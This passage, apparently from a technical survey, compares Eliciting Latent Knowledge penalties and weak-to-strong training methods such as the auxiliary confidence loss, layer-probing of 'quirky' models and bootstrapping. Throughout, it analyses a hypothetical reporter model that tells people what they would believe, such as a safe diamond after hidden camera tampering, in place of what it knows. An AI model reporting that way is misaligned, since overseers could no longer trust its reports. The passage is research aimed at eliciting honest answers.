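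Early stopping can help only if the student learns the correct answers before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyzes a case in which it does. Each example contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The supervisor is a linear model that can only guess on examples with only hard signals. The student is a two-layer network that can learn both kinds. When an example has both, the supervisor can use the easy signal to label it correctly, and the student can then learn the hard signal from it. With plenty of data, the student provably reaches almost zero test error while it still disagrees with a noticeable share of its training labels. In the paper's experiments, training the student until it fit every label raised its error close to the supervisor's. With less data, the student can sometimes fit all the labels and still generalize well, so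 early stopping is not always necessary.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) saw a similar order in real language models. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt named one kind of character and to follow a faulty rule when it named another. The models often learned the correct answers first and the faulty rule later. In five combinations of model and dataset, the error on held-out data rose substantially before the model had learned the faulty behavior. The data may partly explain this order, since many training labels were correct and the faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer.

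The large-predictor counterexample implies the reverse order. If translating is more complex than imitating, a student that learns simple things first will learn to imitate first, and there will be no good moment to stop training. Burns and colleagues observed accuracy rise and then fall, which suggests that their students were not in that situation. The counterexample may still hold for larger models, but it doesn't explain the 2023 results.

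Complexity has also helped in choosing training data. Wen and colleagues' AI agents devised a method that treats the supervisor's confidence as a sign that an example contains simple, learnable structure. The student trains for two epochs (passes through the data) on the half of the examples where the supervisor is more confident, then for three on all the data at half the learning rate, so that the noisier labels change its weights less. The method reached a PGR of 0.68 on human preferences between chat responses, against 0.23 for the best earlier method. None of the five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail is a plain penalty on weights.

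### Running time

To answer a question, a human simulator has to do inference in the human's model, while a direct translator can look up the result of inference the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing or capping the time the reporter takes to answer.

Looking up an answer also takes a lot of computation if the predictor is large enough. With 10 trillion nodes, the translator might have to read and combine a great many of them to answer almost any question. If exact inference in the human's model were possible, the simulator would need a fixed amount of computation, so it would be faster than the translator for a large enough predictor. Exact inference about the real world is infeasible. For example, nobody can work out the content of an encrypted message from the ciphertext. However, the simulator only has to match the labels in the training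 data, and those examples may not require hard inference. Where they do, as with an encrypted message, the translator may have no better answer.

Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample much less decisive than the one against complexity. They can't rule out a dataset with inference problems hard enough to make translation the faster method. They also think the hardest part of the problem would be solved if translating saved enough time that the best reporter did it internally, even if it didn't always give the honest answer.

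No weak-to-strong experiment penalizes the student's running time. Linear probes come nearest, since each one computes only a weighted sum of activations, which is too little to model human reasoning. Burns and colleagues repeated part of their study with linear probes and found much the same pattern as with fine-tuning. But limiting the probe's computation doesn't limit what the underlying model has already computed. The linear students in the science-question experiment, for example, could still copy their supervisors. If a future model already predicts human opinions internally, a fast reporter could read the human's answer from it with almost no further computation.

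### Late values and the quirky models

The predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera will show. A direct translator needs nothing computed after the predictor has determined that the diamond is gone. A human simulator also needs the predicted footage, because a clue might still appear there, for example if the thief's fake screen later tears. Christiano and colleagues therefore penalize the reporter for using values far "downstream" in the predictor's computation. They compare this to attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring those attached to earlier layers.

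The penalty must also cover the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and recompute everything else without penalty. In the pseudocode, the reporter receives the early footage, the actions, and the random numbers from which the predictor generates its values. The penalty includes the time the reporter takes to recompute whatever it needs. Later values add more to the penalty because they require more intermediate steps.

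In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. A reporter under pressure to answer quickly could stop as soon as it established either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Training could select this shortcut if it saves any time on the training examples, and the reporter would then miss the theft.

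Burns and colleagues did not test anything like this penalty, but a separate experiment compared early and late layers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. They trained the models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a plausible but faulty rule when "Bob" appeared. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In another, he decides whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words such as "not" and "never".

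The researchers then trained linear probes on each layer to predict Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of her questions, and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This recreates the tie between the two ELK reporters, because a probe that reads the correct answer and one that reads what the model is about to say score the same on Alice's prompts and disagree only on Bob's.

Probes on middle layers mostly continued to give the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting the model's output. Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing a layer without using any of Bob's data. Let *A*(*l*) be a probe's AUROC at layer *l*, which is the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The rule takes the earliest layer for which

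*A*(*l*) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (*A*max − 0.5),

where *A*max is the highest value at any layer, and both are measured on the kind of data used to train the probe. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.88.

With this rule, the best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe therefore closed 75% of the gap between those two scores, and 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The share closed varied by dataset, from 92% on which hemisphere a city is in to 40% on science questions, excluding two datasets where the gap was too small to measure reliably.

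The late layers still contained the correct answers. A probe trained on the true answers to Bob's questions reached 0.862 on the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. Late probes went wrong because the model's upcoming output fit their training data as well as the correct answers did. Christiano and colleagues give the same reason for avoiding late values, so the rule for choosing a layer partly matches their penalty. The match is loose because the rule is applied after training and doesn't penalize computation.

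The experiment doesn't test the robber counterexample, because its design favors the order the penalty depends on, in which the model computes the truth first. In Alice's prompts, the model's output is the correct answer, so the model normally has to work out the truth before choosing its output. In the robber counterexample, what people will believe is settled before the truth is. A test of the counterexample would need a misleading signal that agrees with every training label and becomes available in an earlier layer than the truth. The earliest informative layer would then probably be the wrong one to use.

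Mallen and colleagues also found that probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models. So there is no sign, at least up to 12 billion parameters, that translation gets harder in the way the complexity counterexample describes. Probes did slightly better in models fine-tuned with LoRA, closing 56% of the gap on average, compared with 53% in fully fine-tuned models. But LoRA limited how much the model changed when it learned Bob's errors and did not limit the probe, so it may have helped by leaving more of the original knowledge in place.

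Later experiments gave more mixed results for a related approach, in which a detector flags answers that the model seems to produce in an unusual way. Mallen and colleagues fitted detectors to Alice's easy questions and separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. Johnston and colleagues suspected that the detectors were partly recognizing the name, so they used 16 names for each kind of character and held some out for testing. Detection became harder on most datasets. Their best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. This weakens the case for flagging suspicious answers more than the case for reading middle layers, because the researchers were detecting Bob's behavior, not extracting the correct answers. *MechELK* (2026) returns to extraction with a method that looks for knowledge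 in a model's internal features, and uses quirky models as one of three benchmarks.

Intermediate layers can also reveal something a model avoids saying. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. They recovered the word with the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to its intermediate layers, and with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. Questioning the model alone also worked, so the secret was not very well hidden.

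### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, which would be meaningless in a predictor that uses those nodes for something else. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues propose a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter would work with.

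Counting them directly is impossible, so their algorithm looks for the simplest predictor that would give sensible answers with the same reporter. Writing *C* for complexity, and leaving out the terms for how well the pieces fit together, the penalty is

*C*(reporter) + *C*(actual predictor) − *C*(simplest compatible predictor).

The last two terms nearly cancel for a translator, because it already contains much of the information that specifies its predictor. They don't for a simulator, because a much simpler predictor would be enough.

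This can reverse the result of a plain complexity penalty. As an invented example, suppose the simulator has a complexity of 50, the translator 300 and the predictor 1,000, so that a plain penalty favors the simulator. If the simplest predictor that works with the simulator has a complexity of 100, the simulator's penalty is 50 + 1,000 − 100 = 950. If the simplest predictor that works with the translator has a complexity of 900, the translator's penalty is 300 + 1,000 − 900 = 400, so this penalty favors the translator.

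The counterexample is a simulator that memorizes the predictor. Before each answer, it quickly checks the predictor and answers with nonsense if anything differs from what it has stored. It therefore works with only one predictor. In the example above, its penalty would be 50 for simulating plus 1,000 for the stored description, far more than the translator's. But if the predictor could be described with a complexity of only 150, the memorizing simulator's penalty would be 200, while the translator's would still be at least 300.

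A predictor can be enormous and still have a short description. One that simulates physics, for example, may have a vast number of nodes but applies the same few laws to every atom. The penalties on complexity, running time and compatibility can then all fail for the same predictor. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this completely settled, because such a predictor also needs a complex starting state that includes people and everything it knows about their psychology. They doubt that this makes the penalty work, since a human simulator also captures the part of the predictor that describes people.

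This penalty has no counterpart in weak-to-strong training. Weight decay, LoRA and early stopping restrict a single student, and none of them depends on whether its answers would still make sense if the underlying model were replaced. Even a basic version of the experiment would have to train alternative predictors alongside the reporter and check whether the answers they produce together are plausible, including the probabilities they give to unusual events. If those probabilities weren't checked, the simplest compatible predictor would be one that always gives unusual events zero probability.

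## The auxiliary confidence loss

Weight decay, dropout and LoRA restrict how a student changes during fine-tuning, but training still rewards it for giving the weak supervisor's label. The auxiliary confidence loss changes the objective so that training also partly rewards the student for giving its own answer, even where that answer contradicts the supervisor. Burns and colleagues found it the most effective of their methods on the language tasks, although later experiments with it have had mixed results.

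### The formula

For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the probability that the student gives to "yes", and *w* the probability that the supervisor gave to it. Let *ŷ* be the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if *p* is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The loss is

(1 − α) × CE(*p*, *w*) + α × CE(*p*, *ŷ*),

where CE(*p*, *m*) = −*m* ln *p* − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *p*) is the cross-entropy between a prediction *p* and a target *m*. The first term rewards agreement with the supervisor, and the second rewards confidence in whatever the student already answers. Setting α to 0 gives naive fine-tuning, while setting it to 1 removes the influence of the labels.

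Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the two terms combine into one:

CE(*p*, (1 − α)*w* + α*ŷ*).

In effect, the student trains on a mixture of the supervisor's label and its own rounded answer. Burns and colleagues relate this to self-training and entropy minimization, two established ways to learn from unlabeled data. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method for finding what a model represents as true, also has a confidence term.

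Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch of 32 examples, so that exactly half of the predictions lie above it. Suppose a batch had only four examples, with predictions of 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would harden all four to "yes", and a student with a slight bias toward "yes" could reinforce that bias until it gave the same answer to everything. A batch threshold would harden the lower two to "no". The batch threshold made little difference for most model pairs and datasets, but helped significantly in a few cases.

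This threshold depends on half of the answers being "yes", which was roughly true because the researchers had balanced their datasets. But in random batches of 32 from a balanced dataset, the number of true "yes" answers differs from 16 by about two on average, so even a student that ranked every example correctly would get about two wrong hardened answers per batch.

α rose linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the weak labels dominated at the start. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

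### Why a disagreement can last

An invented example shows how the loss protects a disagreement. Suppose that the correct answer is 1, the supervisor gives a hard label of 0, the threshold is fixed at 0.5, and the student believes 1. With α = 0.75, the student's target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Training moves *p* toward 0.75, which still rounds to 1, so the target stays where it is and the disagreement sustains itself. The student's loss on this example is then

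−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25 ≈ 0.56 nats.

The pull toward the wrong label is also weaker from the start. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's log-odds is *p* minus the target. When *p* is 0.9, the gradient is 0.9 under naive fine-tuning and 0.15 under the confidence loss.

With α = 0.5, the target is 0.5, exactly at the threshold. The student's *p* falls toward 0.5, and a small update from another example can then push it below. The student's hardened answer becomes 0, the target falls to 0, and the student ends up agreeing with the supervisor.

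Soft labels make disagreement easier to sustain. The table gives the target probability of the correct answer, again with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Supervisor's probability for the correct answer | Student right, α = 0.5 | Student right, α = 0.75 | Student wrong, α = 0.5 | Student wrong, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.825 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
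| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The loss protects the student's right and wrong answers equally from conflicting labels. The student can therefore keep a wrong answer even when the supervisor assigns the correct label with full confidence.

The confidence loss also isn't lowest for a truthful student. A student that perfectly imitates hard labels has a loss of zero, because its answer always matches both the label and itself. In the earlier calculation with 20% wrong labels and 95% confidence, a truthful student's loss was 0.59 nats per example higher than an imitator's. With a fixed threshold, the confidence loss multiplies that difference by 1 − α, which gives about 0.29 nats at α = 0.5 and 0.15 at α = 0.75. Over 10,000 examples, α = 0.75 reduces the imitator's advantage from about 8,500 bits to about 2,100. A smaller complexity penalty on the imitator would therefore be enough to offset its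 advantage, but without a penalty the imitator still has the lower loss.

The answer the student settles on depends on its predictions a little way into training, when α has risen enough to protect a disagreement with a hard label. Burns and colleagues trained for two passes through the data on the language tasks. With a maximum of 0.75, α passes 0.5 about a quarter of the way through the first pass. By then the student has seen no example more than once, so it has had little chance to memorize individual labels, but it may have learned a general pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

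### The 2023 results

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance, and on many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. On the seven tasks where Burns and colleagues compared the two methods, fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting the student with five weakly labeled examples.

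Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with naive fine-tuning. The loss also had little effect or did some harm in certain cases where the student was not much larger than its supervisor, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. Student size may not fully explain this, because the largest students also had the higher α. When the supervisor is very confident, a student's disagreement with it barely persists at an α of 0.5 but is fairly secure at 0.75. Varying α at a fixed student size would separate the effect of α from that of size.

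The gains came with less imitation, as Burns and colleagues had intended. Students trained with the loss agreed with their supervisors much less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a handful of the most successful cases, a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was lower than its own accuracy. When questions have two possible answers, this can happen only if the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student is right on 85%, and they agree on 80%. The student then repeats the supervisor's mistake on 12.5% of questions and corrects it on 17.5%.

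The loss also reduced the benefit of better early stopping. For large gaps between supervisor and student, using the correct labels instead of the weak ones to decide when to stop added only about 5 points of PGR, compared with about 15 under naive fine-tuning. This is expected from the formula, which weakens the pull toward a wrong label once the student has settled on a different answer.

Burns and colleagues report negative results with confidence losses on highly unbalanced data, and also when they left out their rebalancing procedure. If only 10% of the answers are "yes", a threshold that hardens half of each batch to "yes" will be wrong on at least 40% of the examples. Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the right proportions from the weak labels, but a supervisor that consistently overlooks one kind of case, such as hidden tampering, would make that estimate wrong.

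### Replications on language tasks

EleutherAI also tested the loss on its Llama 3 8B student, with α at 0.5 and the threshold at the median of the last 32 predictions. The loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the evidence for an average benefit was weak (*p* = 0.135 in a paired *t*-test and 0.079 in a Wilcoxon test, both one-sided).

EleutherAI had not expected the loss to have a large effect on models this small. It assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. On those assumptions, the student had about one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, which placed the experiment in a region of Burns and colleagues' results where the loss made little difference. The experiment is therefore consistent with the 2023 results but does not test the large gain at the top of the range.

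*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used a larger student, Qwen-14B, with two supervisors of different quality. The datasets were SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension). The table shows PGR in percent. The last two columns are for an adaptive version of the confidence loss and the paper's own selective method.

| Dataset and supervisor | Naive | Confidence loss | Adaptive version | Selective method |
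|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-2 | 46 | 61 | 32 | 65 |
| SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | 45 | 59 | 60 | 71 |
| BoolQ, GPT-2 | 4 | −11 | −8 | 15 |
| BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | 18 | 33 | 26 | 41 |
| CosmosQA, GPT-2 | 21 | 27 | 3 | 35 |
| CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B | 21 | 21 | 9 | 45 |

The confidence loss clearly helped on SciQ with both supervisors, but on BoolQ the result depended on the supervisor. Under GPT-2, which was right 65% of the time, the student reached 66% with naive fine-tuning and only 62% with the confidence loss. Under Qwen-1.8B, which was right 79% of the time, the loss raised the student from 81% to almost 83%. The student and the dataset were the same, so the difference must come from what the student learned from the labels. One explanation that fits the formula is that GPT-2's labels gave the student too poor an idea of the task early in training, and the loss then reinforced its confused answers.

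### Reinforcing the student's own mistakes

Experiments with images show a larger failure of the same kind. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) used as its student CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with text. Image classifiers supervised it on pictures from 345 categories in six visual styles. With a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image features, the confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on four styles but far worse on the other two. On infographics, the student reached 18.4% with the confidence loss and 30.6% with cross-entropy, against 31.7% for its supervisor. On quick drawings, it reached 30.6% with the confidence loss and 45.6% with cross-entropy, against 46.7% for its supervisor.

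In both cases the student's answers were probably poor early in training. The supervisor was weakest on infographics, so its labels were least useful there. Quick drawings differ greatly from CLIP's pretraining images, and CLIP classifies them badly without fine-tuning. A newly attached linear classifier also doesn't yet connect CLIP's features to the categories, so the first answers that the loss hardens come largely from a short period of training on weak labels. With 345 categories, a batch is too small to balance the classes as Burns and colleagues did.

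The paper's own method, class prototype learning, gives the student a better starting point. Each category's classifier starts as CLIP's text representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and is then adjusted using the supervisor's soft predictions. This student reached 46.1% on infographics, close to the ceiling of 50.8%, which shows that CLIP could do much better on the same images. The result doesn't isolate the cause, because the method has no confidence term and changes more than the starting point.

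On BoolQ, infographics and quick drawings, the students did worse than their supervisors. A perfect imitator would have matched its supervisor, so these students must have added mistakes of their own. A low PGR under the confidence loss is therefore poor evidence that a student is a human simulator unless the researchers also check which mistakes it makes.

### Which part of the loss matters

Several variants also encourage confidence but change how the student comes to disagree with its weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues tried simpler terms that push the student's probability away from 0.5. These helped in preliminary tests with linear probes but generally did worse than the main loss in fine-tuning. EleutherAI tested a variant that mixes the student's own prediction into the target without rounding it, which amounts to penalizing the prediction's entropy. This variant did no better than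 plain cross-entropy.

Rounding matters because it gives the student a fixed point where its answer can stay. If an entropy penalty is used instead, the student can keep its answer at 1 against a hard label of 0 only if α is above about 0.78. When α is 0.5 or 0.75, training moves the answer to the label from any starting point, although more slowly than naive fine-tuning does.

Burns and colleagues also tried a "product" loss, which sets the target in proportion to the student's probability multiplied by the supervisor's. If the student gives 99% to one answer and the supervisor gives 90% to the other, the target for the student's answer is about 92%. The label therefore has less influence when the student is confident, but the target is always a little closer to the supervisor's view than the student's prediction is, so the disagreement gradually shrinks. In preliminary experiments on two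 language tasks, the product loss beat naive fine-tuning but did worse than the confidence loss. It treats each example separately, so researchers could perhaps extend it to text generation. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the product loss did slightly worse than the confidence loss in four of the six comparisons and much better in one.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced the fixed α with a weight that changes from example to example. They wanted the student to rely on its own answer when it was confident and on the supervisor's otherwise. Their formula simplifies to

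β = *p*(supervisor's answer) / [*p*(supervisor's answer) + *p*(student's answer)],

where both probabilities are the student's. If the two answers are the same, β is 0.5. If the student gives 90% to its own answer and 10% to the supervisor's, β is only 0.1, which leaves 90% of the weight on the weak label. The formula as printed therefore does the opposite of what Guo and colleagues describe, giving the student's answer the least weight when its disagreement is most confident.

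The adaptive loss nevertheless did slightly better than the fixed version in their image experiments. When the student had only the supervisor's predictions to learn from, the gain was between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and iNaturalist. The results also varied less with the settings. In the CLIP experiments, the adaptive version avoided the two large failures, scoring 33.8% on infographics and 47.8% on quick drawings. If those experiments used the printed formula, this is probably because the student deferred to the supervisor. Its average of 60.7% was also close to the 61.1% of ordinary distillation, which trains the student on the supervisor's soft predictions with no confidence term. On the language tasks in the table above, the adaptive loss did worse than naive fine-tuning in four of six cases.

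Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, offer a theoretical reason why confidence might help. They prove a bound of the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + residual,

where the misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the supervisor's, and both errors and the misfit are averages over possible training runs. For cross-entropy, the bound becomes more favorable as the entropy of the student's predictions falls, if the other terms stay the same. Xu and colleagues point out that the auxiliary confidence loss encourages this. However, the other terms need not stay the same. The residual is a product that includes the student's distance from the truth, so a student that becomes confident in wrong answers can lose the whole benefit.

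Their experiments also suggest that some of the benefit comes from making the student more confident, rather than from letting it disagree with the supervisor. They trained reward models on harmlessness and helpfulness preference data, with six pairs of supervisor and student on each. On harmlessness, the confidence loss did worse than plain cross-entropy for five of the six pairs, even though they reported the best of several settings. On helpfulness, it did better for all six, by less than 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. Reverse cross-entropy also did better than plain cross-entropy for all six helpfulness pairs, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. That loss pushes the student toward full confidence in the supervisor's preferred answer, so it does nothing to preserve the student's disagreements.

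Xu and colleagues tested a loss that uses reverse cross-entropy on the labels the supervisor is least sure of and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest. It beat the auxiliary confidence loss for 11 of the 12 pairs, though usually by less than one point. They also found it easier to tune, since the auxiliary loss needs a carefully chosen warm-up.

Other methods try to determine when the student should keep its own answer over the weak label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses other datasets with known correct answers to train the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. This did better than the confidence loss in all six comparisons, including BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor. With the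 Qwen-1.8B supervisor, removing the probability estimate lowered PGR on CosmosQA from 45% to 21%.

The estimate separates knowledge from confidence, which the auxiliary loss can't do. But it needs correct answers to some questions, and it must still be accurate on questions nobody can check. In the experiments, it transfers between subjects and levels of difficulty within ordinary benchmarks, but this doesn't show that it would detect when the student confidently gives the human's answer despite having better information.

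### How close the match is to regularizing the reporter

Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as regularization toward what the pretrained model already knows. Like the ELK strategy of regularizing the reporter, it adds a term to the training loss in the hope of avoiding imitation. The ELK penalties target the human simulator's computation, but the confidence loss doesn't depend on how the student computes its answer. A direct translator and a human simulator would get the same credit for being confident, and the simulator would have the lower total loss on hard labels.

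By the criteria for judging matches, the confidence loss is therefore only a nominal match for the structural penalties. It is somewhat closer to the forgiving loss, since both penalize honest disagreement less. But the forgiving loss depends on people recognizing when they might be wrong, while the confidence loss depends on the student's early answers being right.

EleutherAI suggests a Bayesian reading of weak-to-strong generalization that helps explain the difference. In this reading, the training data support the supervisor's faulty rules more than the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior for the truth. The confidence loss slows the student's movement away from that prior. Christiano and colleagues instead try to construct a prior that would favor translation in any predictor. The SmartVault reporter is also a new component, so it may have no useful answers to preserve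 when training begins.

An experiment by EleutherAI shows the limits of relying on the prior. The researchers relabeled the training data with the student's own predictions, trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels, and repeated the process once. Performance did not consistently improve. EleutherAI expects that many more rounds would lead the student to whatever function is most salient to it, even if it is unrelated to the task.

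### A counterexample to the confidence loss

Christiano and colleagues did not consider this loss, but their method suggests a counterexample. Suppose a student has learned from a vast amount of human writing and, when asked whether the diamond is safe, most readily gives the answer a person watching the footage would give. The student's internal computation also contains the fact that a thief has replaced the diamond, but extracting that fact takes further training, so the student's first confident answer is already the human's.

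If the human label is also "safe", the label and the student's hardened prediction agree. With a soft label, the loss increases the student's confidence in the mistake. If the supervisor is 70% sure the diamond is safe, the student's target is 70% under naive fine-tuning, but 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 = 92.5% with α = 0.75.

Correcting the label may not change the student's answer. If an overseer with better information relabels the example as "stolen", the target for "stolen" is only 0.25, so the student can keep answering "safe". Many consistent corrections might still teach it a different general rule, but the loss would counteract each one, which could undermine ELK strategies that rely on giving human labelers more information.

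By the time α is large enough to protect a disagreement, the student may already be confidently repeating the supervisor's mistakes on questions it has the information to answer correctly. If so, training with the confidence loss should leave those mistakes in place at least as often as naive fine-tuning does, and with higher confidence.

The 2023 successes don't contradict this, because the largest students seem to have usually started with correct disagreements for the loss to preserve. Even under naive fine-tuning, they were poor at imitating their supervisors' mistakes. When Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the loss recovered very little of the performance gap.

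How quickly a student learns its supervisor's mistakes should also matter. In another experiment, Burns and colleagues created sets of weak labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the students learned to reproduce them much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes. Students could learn such a simple pattern before α has risen far enough to protect the correct answer. If so, a longer warm-up should make the confidence loss less effective, but it should do less damage when the errors are hard to learn.

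A direct test would change only the student's starting point. Researchers could take two copies of a model, briefly train one to report what people believe and the other to give correct answers, and then fine-tune both with the same weak labels and α. The counterexample predicts that the first copy will keep repeating the supervisor's mistakes while the second corrects many of them. If both copies answered correctly, that would count against the prediction, provided the first had begun with the human's answers and had trained for long enough.

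## Bootstrapping through intermediate models, and strategies that improve the supervisor

Structural penalties and the confidence loss are meant to change what a model learns from a given set of labels. Better labels would address the problem earlier. If the training data included thefts that look normal on camera but that the labelers know about, a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get those cases wrong, and training would favor the direct translator.

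### Three ways to get better labels

Christiano and colleagues first suggest having a trusted operator run the SmartVault by hand, try to fool other people, and then label what happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who considers only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer therefore misses the tampering that the operator's label records.

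However, the operator's trick uses only concepts that people have, so a reporter could check all hundred weaknesses by reasoning within the human's model of the world more thoroughly than any person does. Perfect inference is infeasible, but the reporter only has to do as well as the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts normal footage after the attack, it has identified the weakness, and the reporter can probably find it too. If the predictor has missed the weakness, the direct translator will also answer wrongly. The two reporters therefore again do equally well on the training data. Their answers differ once the AI exploits something outside the human model, such as an unknown physical effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

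Another strategy uses AI assistants to expand what people understand. Developers might train the assistants through debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, or through iterated amplification, which breaks hard tasks into subtasks that people can evaluate. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work and that the assistants are honest. An operator who had learned about the transistor effect could exploit it and label the result correctly.

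The counterexample to this strategy is that gradient descent may be more efficient than the way people learn. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its loss, whether or not anyone could explain the result. People learn by what Christiano and colleagues call "doing science", which covers everything from reading to running experiments. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does could take far more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape. People could therefore reach ELK's limit on computation with large gaps left in their understanding. The reporter could then reason with the best model that people had reached, and miss any tampering that exploits the gaps.

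Imitative generalization tries to close those gaps by having people adopt whatever gradient descent finds. It considers possible changes to the human's model of the world and learns to predict what forecasts people, with AI assistants, would make after adopting each one. It then searches for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. One way to write this is to choose the change *Z* that maximizes

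log *P*(footage | *Z*) + log *P*(*Z*),

where the first term measures how well people who had adopted *Z* would forecast the footage, and the second how plausible they find *Z* to begin with. People would then use the improved model to run the vault and label the results.

In the counterexample, the best model has no node for "diamond" or "robber". It might also keep the nodes but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. In either case, people could forecast the footage extremely well and still be unable to tell from the model whether the diamond is in the room. To find out, they would have to work out which parts of the new model correspond to familiar objects, which is the problem they started with. Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a model uses to represent the world. They think people might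 quickly recognize the right correspondence once they had the model, but they have no procedure that would find it for every possible model. They conclude that debate, amplification and imitative generalization leave ELK unsolved even if all the other difficulties with those methods can be overcome.

### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapping improves the supervisor by replacing it. Developers would first align a model slightly more capable than people, then use it to align a more capable one, and continue upward. Burns and colleagues tested the idea with a sequence of language models of growing size:

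1. They trained a somewhat larger model on the smallest model's labels, as in the ordinary experiment.
2. This student then became the supervisor, and its labels trained the next model.
3. They repeated the process until they reached the largest model.

Each chain used two intermediate model sizes and so had three rounds of training. In chess, bootstrapping raised PGR, especially for the larger students. Accuracy kept rising as the student became larger relative to its supervisor, whereas under direct supervision it leveled off. Preliminary experiments showed only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modeling.

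Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how recovery changed under naive fine-tuning as the gap widened. Recovery fell in chess, so several small steps should beat one big step there, but they should not on the other tasks, where recovery held steady or rose.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a weak supervisor scores 40%, and three larger models have ceilings of 55%, 70% and 85%. If each student recovers a share *r* of the gap between its own supervisor and its own ceiling, then

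student = supervisor + *r* × (ceiling − supervisor).

| Recovery per step | Smallest student | Middle student | Largest student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 58.8 | 71.9 |
| 20% | 43.0 | 48.4 | 55.7 |

If each small step recovers 50% of the gap and training the largest model directly on the weak supervisor's labels recovers only 10%, as in the chess pattern, the chain reaches about 72% and direct training reaches 44.5%. If each small step recovers 20% and direct training recovers 50%, direct training does better, with 62.5% against about 56% for the chain. To match the chain, direct training has to recover about 35% of the gap when each step recovers 20%, and about 71% when each step recovers 50%.

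The explanation is less complete than it first appears. If recovery is the same for small and large gaps, the chain should still do better than the jump, because each new supervisor is better than the last. With 10% recovery everywhere, roughly the rate in reward modeling, the chain would reach 48.4% and the jump 44.5%. That advantage is less than a tenth of the full gap, so preliminary experiments could easily have missed it. But the formula also assumes that only a supervisor's accuracy matters. A model trained on weak labels has learned some of its mistakes from its own supervisor. Since a model larger than that supervisor has already learned them, the next student may learn them easily too.

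### Longer chains in 2026

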